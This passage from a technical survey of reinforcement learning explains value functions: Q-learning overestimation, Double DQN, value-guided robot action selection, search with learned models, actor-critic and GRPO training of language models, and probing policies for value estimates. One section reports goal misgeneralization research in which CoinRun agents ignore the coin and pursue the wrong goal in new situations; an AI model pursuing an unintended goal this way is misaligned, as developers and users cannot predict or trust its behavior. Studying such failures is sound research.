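Here α is the step size and b runs over the actions available in s′. Suppose Q(s,a) is 2, the reward is 1, the best action in s′ has an estimated value of 3, and γ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 2.17. Because of the maximum, the target is calculated as if the agent will play greedily from s′ onwards, whatever it does there. The agent can therefore learn from old or random moves.

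Q-learning converges under suitable conditions when it stores its values in a table, but it can diverge when adjustable weights replace the table. Even the tabular version needs a well-chosen step size, α. Kim and Laber (2026), in *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA*, found that performance on two small test problems fell sharply once α passed about 1.0 in one and 0.8 in the other, while very small steps made learning slow.

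DQN has about 1.5 million weights and uses two methods to keep training stable. It stores its last million experiences and trains on random samples of them. It also computes its training targets with a copy of the weights, called the target network, which it updates only every 10,000 steps. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) list the other settings in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, including a discount of 0.99 per step. A step lasts four frames, so a reward seven seconds away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

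Researchers usually report Atari results on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. DQN's median over 49 games was 93.5%, but its scores varied widely from game to game. The last column below is for Double DQN, a later version with a different training target.

| Game | Random play | Human | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 2 | 32 | 401 | 375 |
| Road Runner | 12 | 7,845 | 18,257 | 48,377 |
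| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 6,012 | 15,150 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 11,963 | 8,309 | 4,139 |
| Ms. Pacman | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 3,210 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, random play never scores. DQN starts out by exploring at random, so it has no rewards to learn from.

Later agents scored much higher. Agent57, a DeepMind agent from 2020 that still chooses actions by their learned values, beat the human score in all 57 games of the standard set. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own transition model and searches with it, scored about 45,300 points at Ms. Pacman in experiments from *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020).

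### Why the maximum overestimates

Suppose three actions are each truly worth 10, and the network estimates their values as 10.6, 9.9 and 9.5. The errors average zero, but the maximum estimate is 0.6 too high. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and +1, the maximum over m actions is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, or 0.5 for three actions.

An inflated maximum does no harm in a single choice between equally good actions, but in Q-learning it becomes part of the target for the previous action, whose inflated value then enters the target for the action before that. If every step added a bias of 0.5 in an endless game with γ = 0.99, the total bias b would satisfy b = 0.99(b + 0.5), so b would be 49.5.

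A uniform bias would be harmless, but in practice the bias differs between states and actions, so the agent may prefer situations only because it overrates them. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated its results in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell when its estimates began to rise sharply. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite a slight overestimate.

Double DQN uses one set of weights to select the next action and another to evaluate it:

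target = r + γ Q(s′, b*; θ⁻), where b* maximises Q(s′,b; θ)

Here θ is the current network's weights and θ⁻ is the target network's. In the example, the current network selects the first action because it estimates that action's value at 10.6. If a second network with unrelated errors estimates the three actions at 9.8, 10.3 and 9.9, the target uses 9.8. The second network may err in either direction, but its errors don't affect which action is selected, so they average out.

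This small change raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%. Scores rose in 30 games and fell in 18, even though the settings had been tuned for DQN. In a longer test that began from positions in a human expert's games, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%, and to 116.7% with new settings.

In Double DQN, however, the target network is an old copy of the current one, so their errors are related. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 games. They trained two value functions, each evaluating the other's choices, and let the agent act on their average. Overestimation shrank in 42 games, scores improved in 47, and the typical score was 31% higher.

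Less overestimation did not always lead to better play. When Nagarajan and colleagues put the two functions in entirely separate networks, overestimation fell further and often turned into underestimation, but the gain over Double DQN was only 23%. Giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates again and made play substantially worse. The two value functions seem to learn better when they share layers and data, even though sharing makes their errors more alike.

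### Choosing among sampled actions

An Atari joystick has at most 18 actions. A robot arm might need seven numbers to describe each movement, and with only ten settings for each number there would be ten million combinations to score. One solution is to train a second network, an actor, to output a high-value action. Another is to let a policy propose K actions and have the value network pick among them:

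choose the a from {a₁, …, a_K} that maximises Q(s,a)

Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Your Generalists*, tried this with Octo, a general robot policy trained to imitate recorded demonstrations. Octo follows instructions such as "put the sushi in the pot", but it often grasps imprecisely or lets go at the wrong time. Their value network scores a proposed action, given a camera image and the instruction. It learned from about 175,000 recorded demonstrations, with a reward of −1 at every step except the last three, which earned 0. A high value therefore means the robot should finish soon. This avoids the indecision of a chess player that gives all won positions the same value.

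At each step, the real robot sampled 50 actions from Octo and carried out the one with the highest value. The team ran 20 trials of each task.

| Task | Octo alone | Octo with value network |
|---|---|---|
| Green pepper in pot | 15% | 35% |
| Sweet potato on cloth | 30% | 35% |
| Mushroom on cloth | 35% | 70% |
| Mushroom in pot | 30% | 55% |
| Sushi in pot | 10% | 30% |
| Spoon in pot | 25% | 40% |
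| All tasks | 24% | 44% |

The overall improvement, from 29 successes to 53 in 120 trials, is too large to be explained by chance. The results for individual tasks are much less certain. For example, the gain on the sweet potato task comes from one extra success. In simulation, the same value network raised the average success rates of five policies by 1 to 16 percentage points. Those gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the team tried several settings and reported the best for each policy.

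In a simulated task of putting an eggplant in a basket, Octo succeeded 49% of the time alone and 84% with the value network choosing among its proposed actions. Choosing among those proposals at random left the rate at 49%, and having the value network choose among random actions gave 0%. That failure may be due more to the candidates than to the value network, since a handful of random movements may not include a useful one. But the value network clearly couldn't control the robot without a competent policy to narrow the options.

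Adding more candidates can also lower the success rate. With the main value network, success on the eggplant task rose from 77% with 10 candidates to 84% with 50, then fell to 63% with 100. With a second value network, trained by implicit Q-learning, it fell from 59% with 10 candidates to 35% with 100, well below Octo alone. This is the problem of the maximum again, because the highest score is more likely to be a mistake when there are more candidates. The main network's success rate declined less, probably because its training is designed to lower the values of actions that the recorded data doesn't support.

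A successor, *RoboMonkey* (2025), uses a fine-tuned vision-language model to choose among candidate actions. On real robots, it samples five actions from OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters, and fits a normal distribution to their movements and rotations. It then draws 16 candidates from this distribution, sets the gripper by majority vote, and has the vision-language model pick one. Extra candidates add little computation because the large policy runs only five times. The experiments also test Nakamoto and colleagues' value network, but with 10 candidates and a partly random choice among them. In their own robot trials, Nakamoto and colleagues used 50 candidates and always took the highest-scoring one, so the comparison may understate the older method's performance.

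*Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) estimates how much a perfect judge could improve a newer policy with 2 billion parameters. The policy was tested on 24 simulated tasks. Each task had 30 starting scenes, and the policy ran 16 times from every scene with different random choices. Its first run succeeded in 64.3% of scenes, and at least one of the 16 runs succeeded in 77.4%. Choosing perfectly among complete runs would therefore add about 13 percentage points and leave more than a fifth of the scenes unsolved. A judge that intervened at every step could combine good choices from different runs, so 77.4% is not a strict upper limit for the robot methods above.

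### Getting a good policy out of a value network

The robot's value network learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses only a fixed set of recorded experience. Offline methods often do worse than plain imitation, and many researchers blamed inaccurate values. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by training value functions first and then deriving policies from each in three ways. They separately varied the amount of data used for the values and for the policy, across eight environments and 15,488 training runs.

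Weighted copying imitates the recorded actions but gives each a weight of exp(α × advantage), so that good actions count for more. The gradient method adjusts the policy in whatever direction raises Q, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. Best-of-samples is the rule that the robot used. These are some of the average scores with values from implicit Q-learning:

| Simulated task | Weighted copying | Gradient method | Best-of-samples |
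|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Running cheetah | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 12 | 17 | 24 |

With the same value-learning method, the walker scores 99 or 191 depending on how the policy uses the values. The gradient method matched or beat weighted copying in 15 of 16 settings, partly because a few recorded actions can dominate the copying. An action with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². Copying also can't produce actions outside the range in the data, whereas the gradient method can produce actions slightly beyond it if their estimated values are higher.

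Park and colleagues also found that policies often fail in unfamiliar states. When they let offline agents continue learning from new trials, the agents' choices in recorded states often hardly changed, while their choices in the states they actually visited improved. This suggested using the value network during play as well, to correct the policy's action:

a ← a + β ∇ₐQ(s,a)

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise its value fastest, and β sets the size of the change. This correction doesn't need a transition model or a set of candidates. It outperformed the uncorrected policy and best-of-samples in many of the eight tasks, often by a wide margin.

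The maze was an exception, because the choice of value-learning method mattered more there. The route is long and the only reward is at the goal. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports a similar difficulty on a larger scale. On complex, long tasks, current offline methods gained little from bigger networks, other kinds of policy, groups of value networks or several other changes, although they improved with scale on simpler tasks. The paper attributes this to the length of the tasks, which it argues hampers both value learning and policy learning. In TD learning, errors build up over more steps when the task is longer. The conclusion that learned values are good enough but policies make poor use of them therefore seems safest for short tasks.

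### What search adds outside board games

MuZero uses search in training and in play, and Hamrick and colleagues measured how much each use contributes. They trained versions of it on eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Ms. Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board, and control of three simulated bodies. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

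| Where the program used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Computing targets for the policy | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these and the final test | 100% |

Search during the final test added about 10 points, or 7.4 in a second comparison. Only 9 × 9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, benefited strongly. The network had already gained most of the benefit of search during training, much as in AlphaZero.

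Without search, MuZero acts on its policy head, so the 90.3% figure doesn't measure the value estimator. To test planning without the policy head, the team switched to a breadth-first search guided only by values. Scores fell sharply, even when the true simulator supplied the next states. In Sokoban, five steps of this search are equivalent to one-ply greedy play, which performed substantially worse than the policy head.

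In chess, the value head performed better in the same comparison. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that MuZero's value errors are largest after actions that the policy rarely takes, because those situations seldom occur in training. A greedy player considers all such actions and picks any that it overrates. The size of the action gap may also matter, since a wasted step in Sokoban can often be undone with one more step, while a bad chess move often loses a piece. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

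*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) reports a newer measurement on TD-MPC2, which controls simulated robots and bodies with a learned transition model. Its planner looks several steps ahead and uses an action-value network as the evaluator. It samples 512 short action sequences, then samples again near the best ones. This takes about 9,200 predicted states per action, according to *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026).

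| Task collection | With planner | Policy alone | Copy of the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (average return) | 820 | 560 | 623 |
| Meta-World (success) | 84% | 82% | 87% |
| MyoSuite (success) | 40% | 18% | 35% |
| ManiSkill2 (success) | 65% | 48% | 19% |

The planner takes 4 to 14 times as long per action as the policy alone. It makes almost no difference on Meta-World's manipulation tasks but more than doubles success on MyoSuite, which simulates muscles and joints. The ManiSkill2 averages have error margins of around 50 points, too wide for a firm conclusion.

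On DMControl and MyoSuite, using the policy alone reduces performance much more than it did for MuZero. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) had already reported a gap between TD-MPC2's policy and its planner. A likely reason is that MuZero's policy learns to copy its search, whereas TD-MPC2's learns only to choose actions that its value network rates highly. The last column of the table partly supports this explanation. Goh and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the planner, and it recovered most of the gap on MyoSuite but only about a quarter on DMControl. Running the planner on every second step brought the DMControl return back to 813.

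Adding a planner to a good evaluator doesn't always help. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added a planner to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts without search. Its scores on DMControl fell consistently, although its learned model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. They blame overestimation. The planner looks for actions with high predicted value, including some that the value network never trained on, so it finds actions whose values are overestimated. Scoring each option by the lowest estimate from several value networks largely solved the problem, and the resulting agent improved on leading methods with and without search across more than 50 tasks.

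Chang and colleagues also show that search can fail even when both the model and the values are perfect. In their example, one of ten actions moves the agent along a chain towards a reward, and the other nine make the reward permanently unreachable. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences of three actions finds a successful one 63% of the time. With sequences of ten actions, its chance falls to about one in ten million. An agent that took the action with the highest value at each step would always move along the chain.

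## Critics that train a policy and never act

The value networks in Atari agents and robots choose actions. In actor-critic training, a value network instead evaluates actions that a separate policy has already chosen, and the finished agent runs without it.

### One update in numbers

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and its policy gives each action a probability of 0.5. The critic predicts a return of 0.6 from the current state. The agent goes left and the episode returns 1, so the estimated advantage of going left is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Training then changes the policy's weights θ by

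Δθ = α Â ∇log π(a|s)

where α is the step size, Â is the estimated advantage and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. If the policy simply stores one score per action and converts the scores to probabilities with the usual softmax function, a step size of 1 raises the score for left by 0.2 and lowers the score for right by 0.2. The probability of going left rises from 50% to about 60%. If the episode had returned 0, the advantage would have been −0.6 and the probability would have fallen to about 35%.

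The critic has its own loss, (V(s) − return)², which moves its prediction from 0.6 towards 1. Most of the experiments below use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a version of this method that limits how far one batch of experience can change the policy. With a typical setting, PPO's loss stops pushing up an action's probability once it has risen by 20%.

### Why subtract a prediction?

Training on the raw return instead of the advantage would also improve the policy on average, but the updates would be noisier. Suppose the agent goes left and right equally often, and left wins 70% of the time while right wins 50%, so the state is worth 0.6. With raw returns, every win makes the chosen action more likely, even if it was the worse one. The average change to the score for left is 0.05, with a variance of 0.1475. Subtracting 0.6 from each return keeps the average at 0.05 but cuts the variance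 to 0.0575, so the agent needs about 39% as many episodes to estimate the change equally well.

The average stays the same because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1:

Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

Subtracting a baseline b from every return therefore changes the average update by b × 0, which is zero. This requires that, given the state, the baseline not depend on the action taken, as Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) state in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*. The state value is close to the best baseline, but a poor one also leaves the average update unchanged. In the example, a baseline of 0.2 still gives an average update of 0.05, with a variance of 0.0975.

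Many systems also use the critic to judge what happened after the action. Generalized advantage estimation does this by adding up later TD errors:

Â[t] = δ[t] + γλ δ[t+1] + (γλ)² δ[t+2] + …

Suppose the critic's predictions at three successive states are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the agent then wins for a return of 1, and γ = 1. The TD errors are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. With λ = 1, the errors from each action onward add up to the return minus the baseline, so the second action gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With λ = 0, it gets −0.1, because the critic's prediction fell after it. This discourages a mistake in an episode the agent won if the critic is right, but biases the update if the critic is wrong, because the prediction for the next state depends on the action.

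### Deleting the critic

The policy computes π(a|s) without the critic's output, so after training, deleting a separate critic or the value head of a shared network does not change the agent's behavior. Any influence the critic had on the policy came through weight updates during training.

A critic's accuracy is also a poor guide to whether it could choose actions itself. As a baseline, it estimates one value per state and never has to compare actions. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. If the agent makes no mistakes, the value of a state depends on how many parts remain, not on whether the current part is defective. A critic could therefore predict this value perfectly from features that don't reveal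 which action is right. To act, it would also need a transition model.

Some critics cannot act because they depend on information available only in training. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) gave their critics, but not the policy, the reference solution to each maths problem. This doesn't bias a baseline, because the solution doesn't depend on what the policy writes next.

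### What the critic leaves in the policy

When the actor and critic share layers, the critic's loss also shapes the features that the policy uses. This can help, because the value loss gives a steadier training signal than the policy loss. It can also interfere with the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that features good for predicting returns may be poor for choosing actions.

Researchers have mostly studied this trade-off in Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels a program generates. In *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020), PPO learned much more slowly with fully separate networks than with a shared one. The solution was to keep the networks separate but give the policy network its own value head. After every 32 rounds of policy training, an extra phase trained this head to predict returns, with a penalty for changing the policy's action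 probabilities. The head was used only to put useful features into the policy network. The agent learned faster than with PPO in nearly every game.

The critic also benefited from more training on each batch of data than the policy did. One pass was nearly always enough for the policy. Ordinary PPO worked best with three passes, and Cobbe and colleagues concluded that only the critic needed the extra two.

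In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argued that features learned for predicting value can make a policy worse on new levels. In one game, two levels start with the same layout against different backgrounds, and the agent should move right in both. An ordinary agent takes 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, so with a discount of 0.999, the reward of 10 is worth 9.76 at the start of the shorter level and 9.51 at the start of the longer one. To predict this difference, the network has to recognise the level, for instance by its background. A policy that shares these features may rely on backgrounds too.

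DAAC trains a separate critic and has the policy network predict advantages, which depend less on the length of the level than values do. A second version, IDAAC, also penalises features that reveal which of two observations came first. Each agent was trained on 200 levels per game and scored relative to PPO, whose score is set to 100.

| Method | Training levels | All levels |
|---|---|---|
| Phasic policy gradient | 144.5 | 152.2 |
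| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Phasic policy gradient, which puts value features into the policy, did best on the training levels but worse on the full range of levels. In a test on four games, having DAAC's policy network predict values instead of advantages also lowered its scores on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus also report that PPO agents with less accurate critics generalised better. This evidence is weaker because they varied accuracy by training on between 200 and 10,000 levels, and more levels would improve generalisation and make values harder to memorise in any case.

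Garcin and colleagues measured what the actor and critic learn when they are separate networks. At the end of PPO training in Procgen, they estimated how much information each network's features carried about several quantities, and compared the results with those for a shared network.

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
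| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features contain much more information about how the game unfolds, while the actor's contain more about actions. Separate networks also beat a shared network with four times as many parameters. This seems to contradict the finding that sharing a network is critical in Procgen. The training schedule may explain the difference, because Garcin and colleagues trained the critic for nine passes over each batch and the actor for only one. Their runs were also a quarter as long.

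The actor's 37% gain in value information is surprising, because no gradient from the value loss reaches a separate actor. The actor could have learned to extract this information from the critic's advantages, or the critic could have led it to situations where more of the information was visible. Garcin and colleagues found that the actor's features retained 89.3% of the value information in its observations when the network was shared and 90.1% when the networks were separate, a difference well within the error. The separate actor therefore gained value information because its observations contained more of it, without becoming better at extracting it. A critic can thus affect a policy through the experience it leads the agent to gather, without passing on its ability to evaluate. These are statistical estimates, and they don't show which information the policy uses.

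### When actor and critic point to different goals

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

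The critic had not learned to value the coin either. Over 950 images, its predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or turned back. The actual agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The policy's goal seems to have been to move right, even past the point where the critic's values were highest.

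The actor and critic could disagree past the wall because the agent had never been there in training, so nothing had forced them to agree. In training, reaching the wall meant reaching the coin, so a high value at the wall was an accurate prediction, and moving right was nearly always a good action. The experiment covers only one game, and the critic's low values past the wall may reflect unfamiliar images more than a goal. Still, the experiment shows that developers can't safely infer what a policy will do in new situations from its critic's values. Langosco and colleagues add that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

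### Critics in language-model training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it is trained with reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer. Early systems used PPO with a critic, typically a copy of the language model whose output layer gives a single number. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the critic and the data structures used to train it take up 112 GB of memory.

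In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate these critics are. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths problems and estimated the true value of each partial solution by having the model finish it 256 times. The critic's prediction was within 0.05 of this estimate in only 65% of cases, even late in training. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same partial solution and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected by chance.

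The critics had seemed well trained by a standard measure, because their predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns. A critic can probably do well on this measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, but that doesn't help it compare two possible next steps in the same solution. Most steps barely change the chance of success, so the differences between them are small. The language-model critic's errors evidently did not cancel out in such comparisons, unlike TD-Gammon's shared errors.

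VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. From each intermediate step, the model writes nine extra continuations and uses their average result as the value. These estimates identified the best of the five steps far more reliably than the critic did, so near-ties can't fully explain the critic's failure. The 7-billion-parameter model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time, and the 1.1-billion-parameter model needed only a third. The methods differed only in their value estimates, so better evaluation did help train the policy.

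Most developers chose a cheaper replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is

Â = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If three of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The mean includes the answer's own reward, which a baseline should not, but this only shrinks r − mean by a constant factor, here 7/8. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because it changes how much each question counts.

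The group average still estimates a state value, but only for the question itself. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a good first step in a failed solution becomes less likely along with the mistake that ruined it. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. When the number of answers per batch is fixed, larger groups leave room for fewer questions, and Choi and colleagues show that this makes the updates noisier.

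GRPO spread widely after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls training without a critic the "practical default" and attributes this to the memory a critic needs and the ease of sampling several answers from a language model. According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), group averages generally aren't enough to replace a critic in other kinds of reinforcement learning.

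### Bringing critics back

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between repeated runs. The researchers think that a single forward pass may not allow enough computation for the task. Their alternative critic, which reasons in writing about the partial solution before giving a score from 0 to 10, became steadily more accurate with size.

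They also tested whether each critic could pick the best of several next passages.

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Both critics beat chance, but even the reasoning critic failed to pick the best of eight passages two-thirds of the time. It may also write out later steps of the solution, so its results don't show what an evaluator can do in one pass. General ability isn't enough for this task. GPT-5, which wasn't trained as a critic, had about two and a half times the squared error of the trained 8-billion-parameter critic, even with information about the model it was evaluating. A value depends on which model will finish the solution, and GPT-5 didn't predict accurately enough what that model could do.

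Shan and colleagues used the critics to train a policy. The reasoning critic was a much better evaluator than the ordinary critic, but the policy trained with it was only slightly better, averaging 51.9% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 50.4% with the ordinary critic and 50.2% with GRPO. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks, and each round of training used 2.1 times the resources of standard PPO.

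Other methods, such as VAPO (2025) and SAO (2026), had also reported better results with a critic than with GRPO. Wei and colleagues point out that such comparisons typically used a single batch size, for example 512 answers for VAPO and 128 for SAO. They ran more than 1,200 training runs to find out when a critic is worthwhile. Their explanation starts from how closely an update points in the ideal direction, measured by a cosine that equals 1 for a perfect match:

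expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the highest cosine that any batch size can achieve. A critic reduces ν, but its errors also lower c if training relies on its predictions for later states. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With a batch of 100, PPO's cosine is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. The cosines are equal with a batch of 1,500, and GRPO's is higher with larger batches.

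The training results mostly followed this pattern. In maths, the best PPO version led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16 answers, but GRPO matched or beat every PPO version with batches of 1,024 or more. In longer tasks, where the model operated a computer through typed commands, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, but all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. Each setting in these longer tasks had only one training run, so the exact batch size at which PPO loses its lead is uncertain.

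At small batch sizes, the critic saved more computation than it used. In the computer tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With the largest batch, GRPO matched PPO's results using 18% to 29% less computation. Critics are therefore most useful when each attempt takes a lot of computation, as in long tasks.

Results also depended on how much training relied on the critic's later predictions. With λ = 0.95 and an answer of 1,000 tokens, the final result has almost no weight in the first token's advantage, so the critic's predictions determine nearly all of it. In maths, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied heavily on such predictions but only tied with those that relied on them less. In simulated control tasks, Wei and colleagues also set λ to 1, which reduces the critic to a baseline, a number subtracted from the return.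 Scores stayed within 0.004 of the scores for the PPO version that relied least on later predictions. In those tasks, at least, nearly all of the critic's benefit came from its use as a baseline.

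## Value estimates read from inside trained policies

Once engineers delete the critic after training, a policy has no output that predicts success, but it may still compute such a prediction while choosing an action. Researchers test for this by fitting probes to the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In language models, these probes predict fairly well whether an answer will be right. There is weaker evidence that the models use this information, and very little that they use it to compare options.

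### Fitting a value probe

A researcher runs the policy in many situations and records the hidden state h in each. To estimate a situation's true value, the researcher lets the policy continue from there several times and averages the results, which gives V̂. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w and a constant b that minimise

Σ (w·h + b − V̂)² + α‖w‖²

The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with more weights than examples could fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new data. For example, Choi and colleagues fitted a probe with 5,123 inputs to 4,096 examples. The researcher then tests the probe on new situations, often using AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

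If the probe also reads the policy's answer, it might learn to check that answer instead of predicting how often the policy succeeds. Choi and colleagues avoid this by setting the target for each answer to the fraction of the other answers to the same question that are right. If five of eight answers are right, the target is 4/7 for each right answer and 5/7 for each wrong one, so recognising a right answer doesn't help the probe.

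Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, train their probe by TD learning instead, with a reward only for a correct final answer.

### What a successful probe shows

A probe that works on new data shows that the value can be decoded from the hidden states. The probe may be relying on information about the input, such as the length of a question, since long questions tend to be harder. Researchers need to predict success better from the hidden states than from the input alone to show that the policy has computed something of its own. To show that the policy uses the information, they have to change it and see whether the policy's behaviour changes.

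A baseline of simple features can make hidden states look more informative than they are, because those features may miss information that a language model can find in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their data through the same layers several times. Adding hidden states from early in the answer to a baseline of surface features and the state at the end of the prompt raised AUROC from 0.709 to 0.758, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.008 to 0.089 for the gain. But a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text predicted success better than the hidden states did.

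*Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a control for probes that use a model's hidden states to predict whether it will answer correctly. Researchers give a second model the same questions and train a probe on its hidden states to predict whether the first model will be right. If the second probe is as accurate as the original, the original probably relies on features of the question that any model could detect. If it is less accurate, the first model's hidden states contain information specific to that model, such as whether it recalled a fact.

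A flexible probe can also compute a quantity itself instead of reading it from the model. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered the correct result of a sum with more than 90% accuracy, even when the model gave a wrong answer. The model might have computed the right result internally, or the probe might have read the two numbers and added them. The paper tests this by comparing how well probes recover the numbers with how well they recover the result. A probe that did the addition itself should find the result whenever it could read the numbers. A value probe could similarly learn to judge a question's difficulty from its wording.

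### What an optimal policy has to encode

Suppose training rewards a policy both for its results and for keeping its options open. It adds a bonus of τ times the entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability, and τ is called the temperature. In state s, the best policy then maximises

Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − τ Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

with probabilities that add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the derivative must equal the same constant μ for every action:

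Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) − τ = μ

This makes each probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ). Dividing by the total gives

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

Putting these probabilities back into the first expression gives its maximum, V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ). This is the state's value including the entropy bonus. Taking the logarithm of the policy then gives

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

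For any two actions a and b, V cancels:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) / τ

If two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the policy takes them 73% and 27% of the time, and V is 0.631. If they are worth 0.2 and 0.1, the probabilities are the same, but V is 0.231. The policy's probabilities therefore show how much better one action is than another, but not whether the situation is good or bad.

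Xu and colleagues offer this identity as motivation for looking for value information in language models, not as proof that it is there. The identity is a good reason to expect a capable policy to represent differences in value between actions, but a weaker reason to expect it to represent V, because a network can output the right probabilities without representing V.

In text generation, the identity also links probabilities to TD errors. Each token leads to exactly one next state, s′, and the reward comes only at the end, so before the last token Q(s,a) equals V(s′). The log-probability of a token is then (V(s′) − V(s))/τ, which is the TD error divided by the temperature. An ideal policy's probabilities would therefore show how each token changes the value.

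Real language models are far from this ideal, because they learn mostly from human text and a token's probability also depends on style and grammar. Comparing the model with an earlier version of itself, π₀, can reduce that problem. If training penalises departures from π₀ instead of rewarding entropy, the left side of the identity becomes log π(a|s) − log π₀(a|s), and ordinary wording should largely cancel out. Xu and colleagues used this difference to pick the best of four candidate passages at each step of a maths solution. Averaged over three models, accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 66.1% for picking at random, so in practice the identity was not a reliable way to get an evaluator out of a policy.

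### Reading expected reward from hidden states

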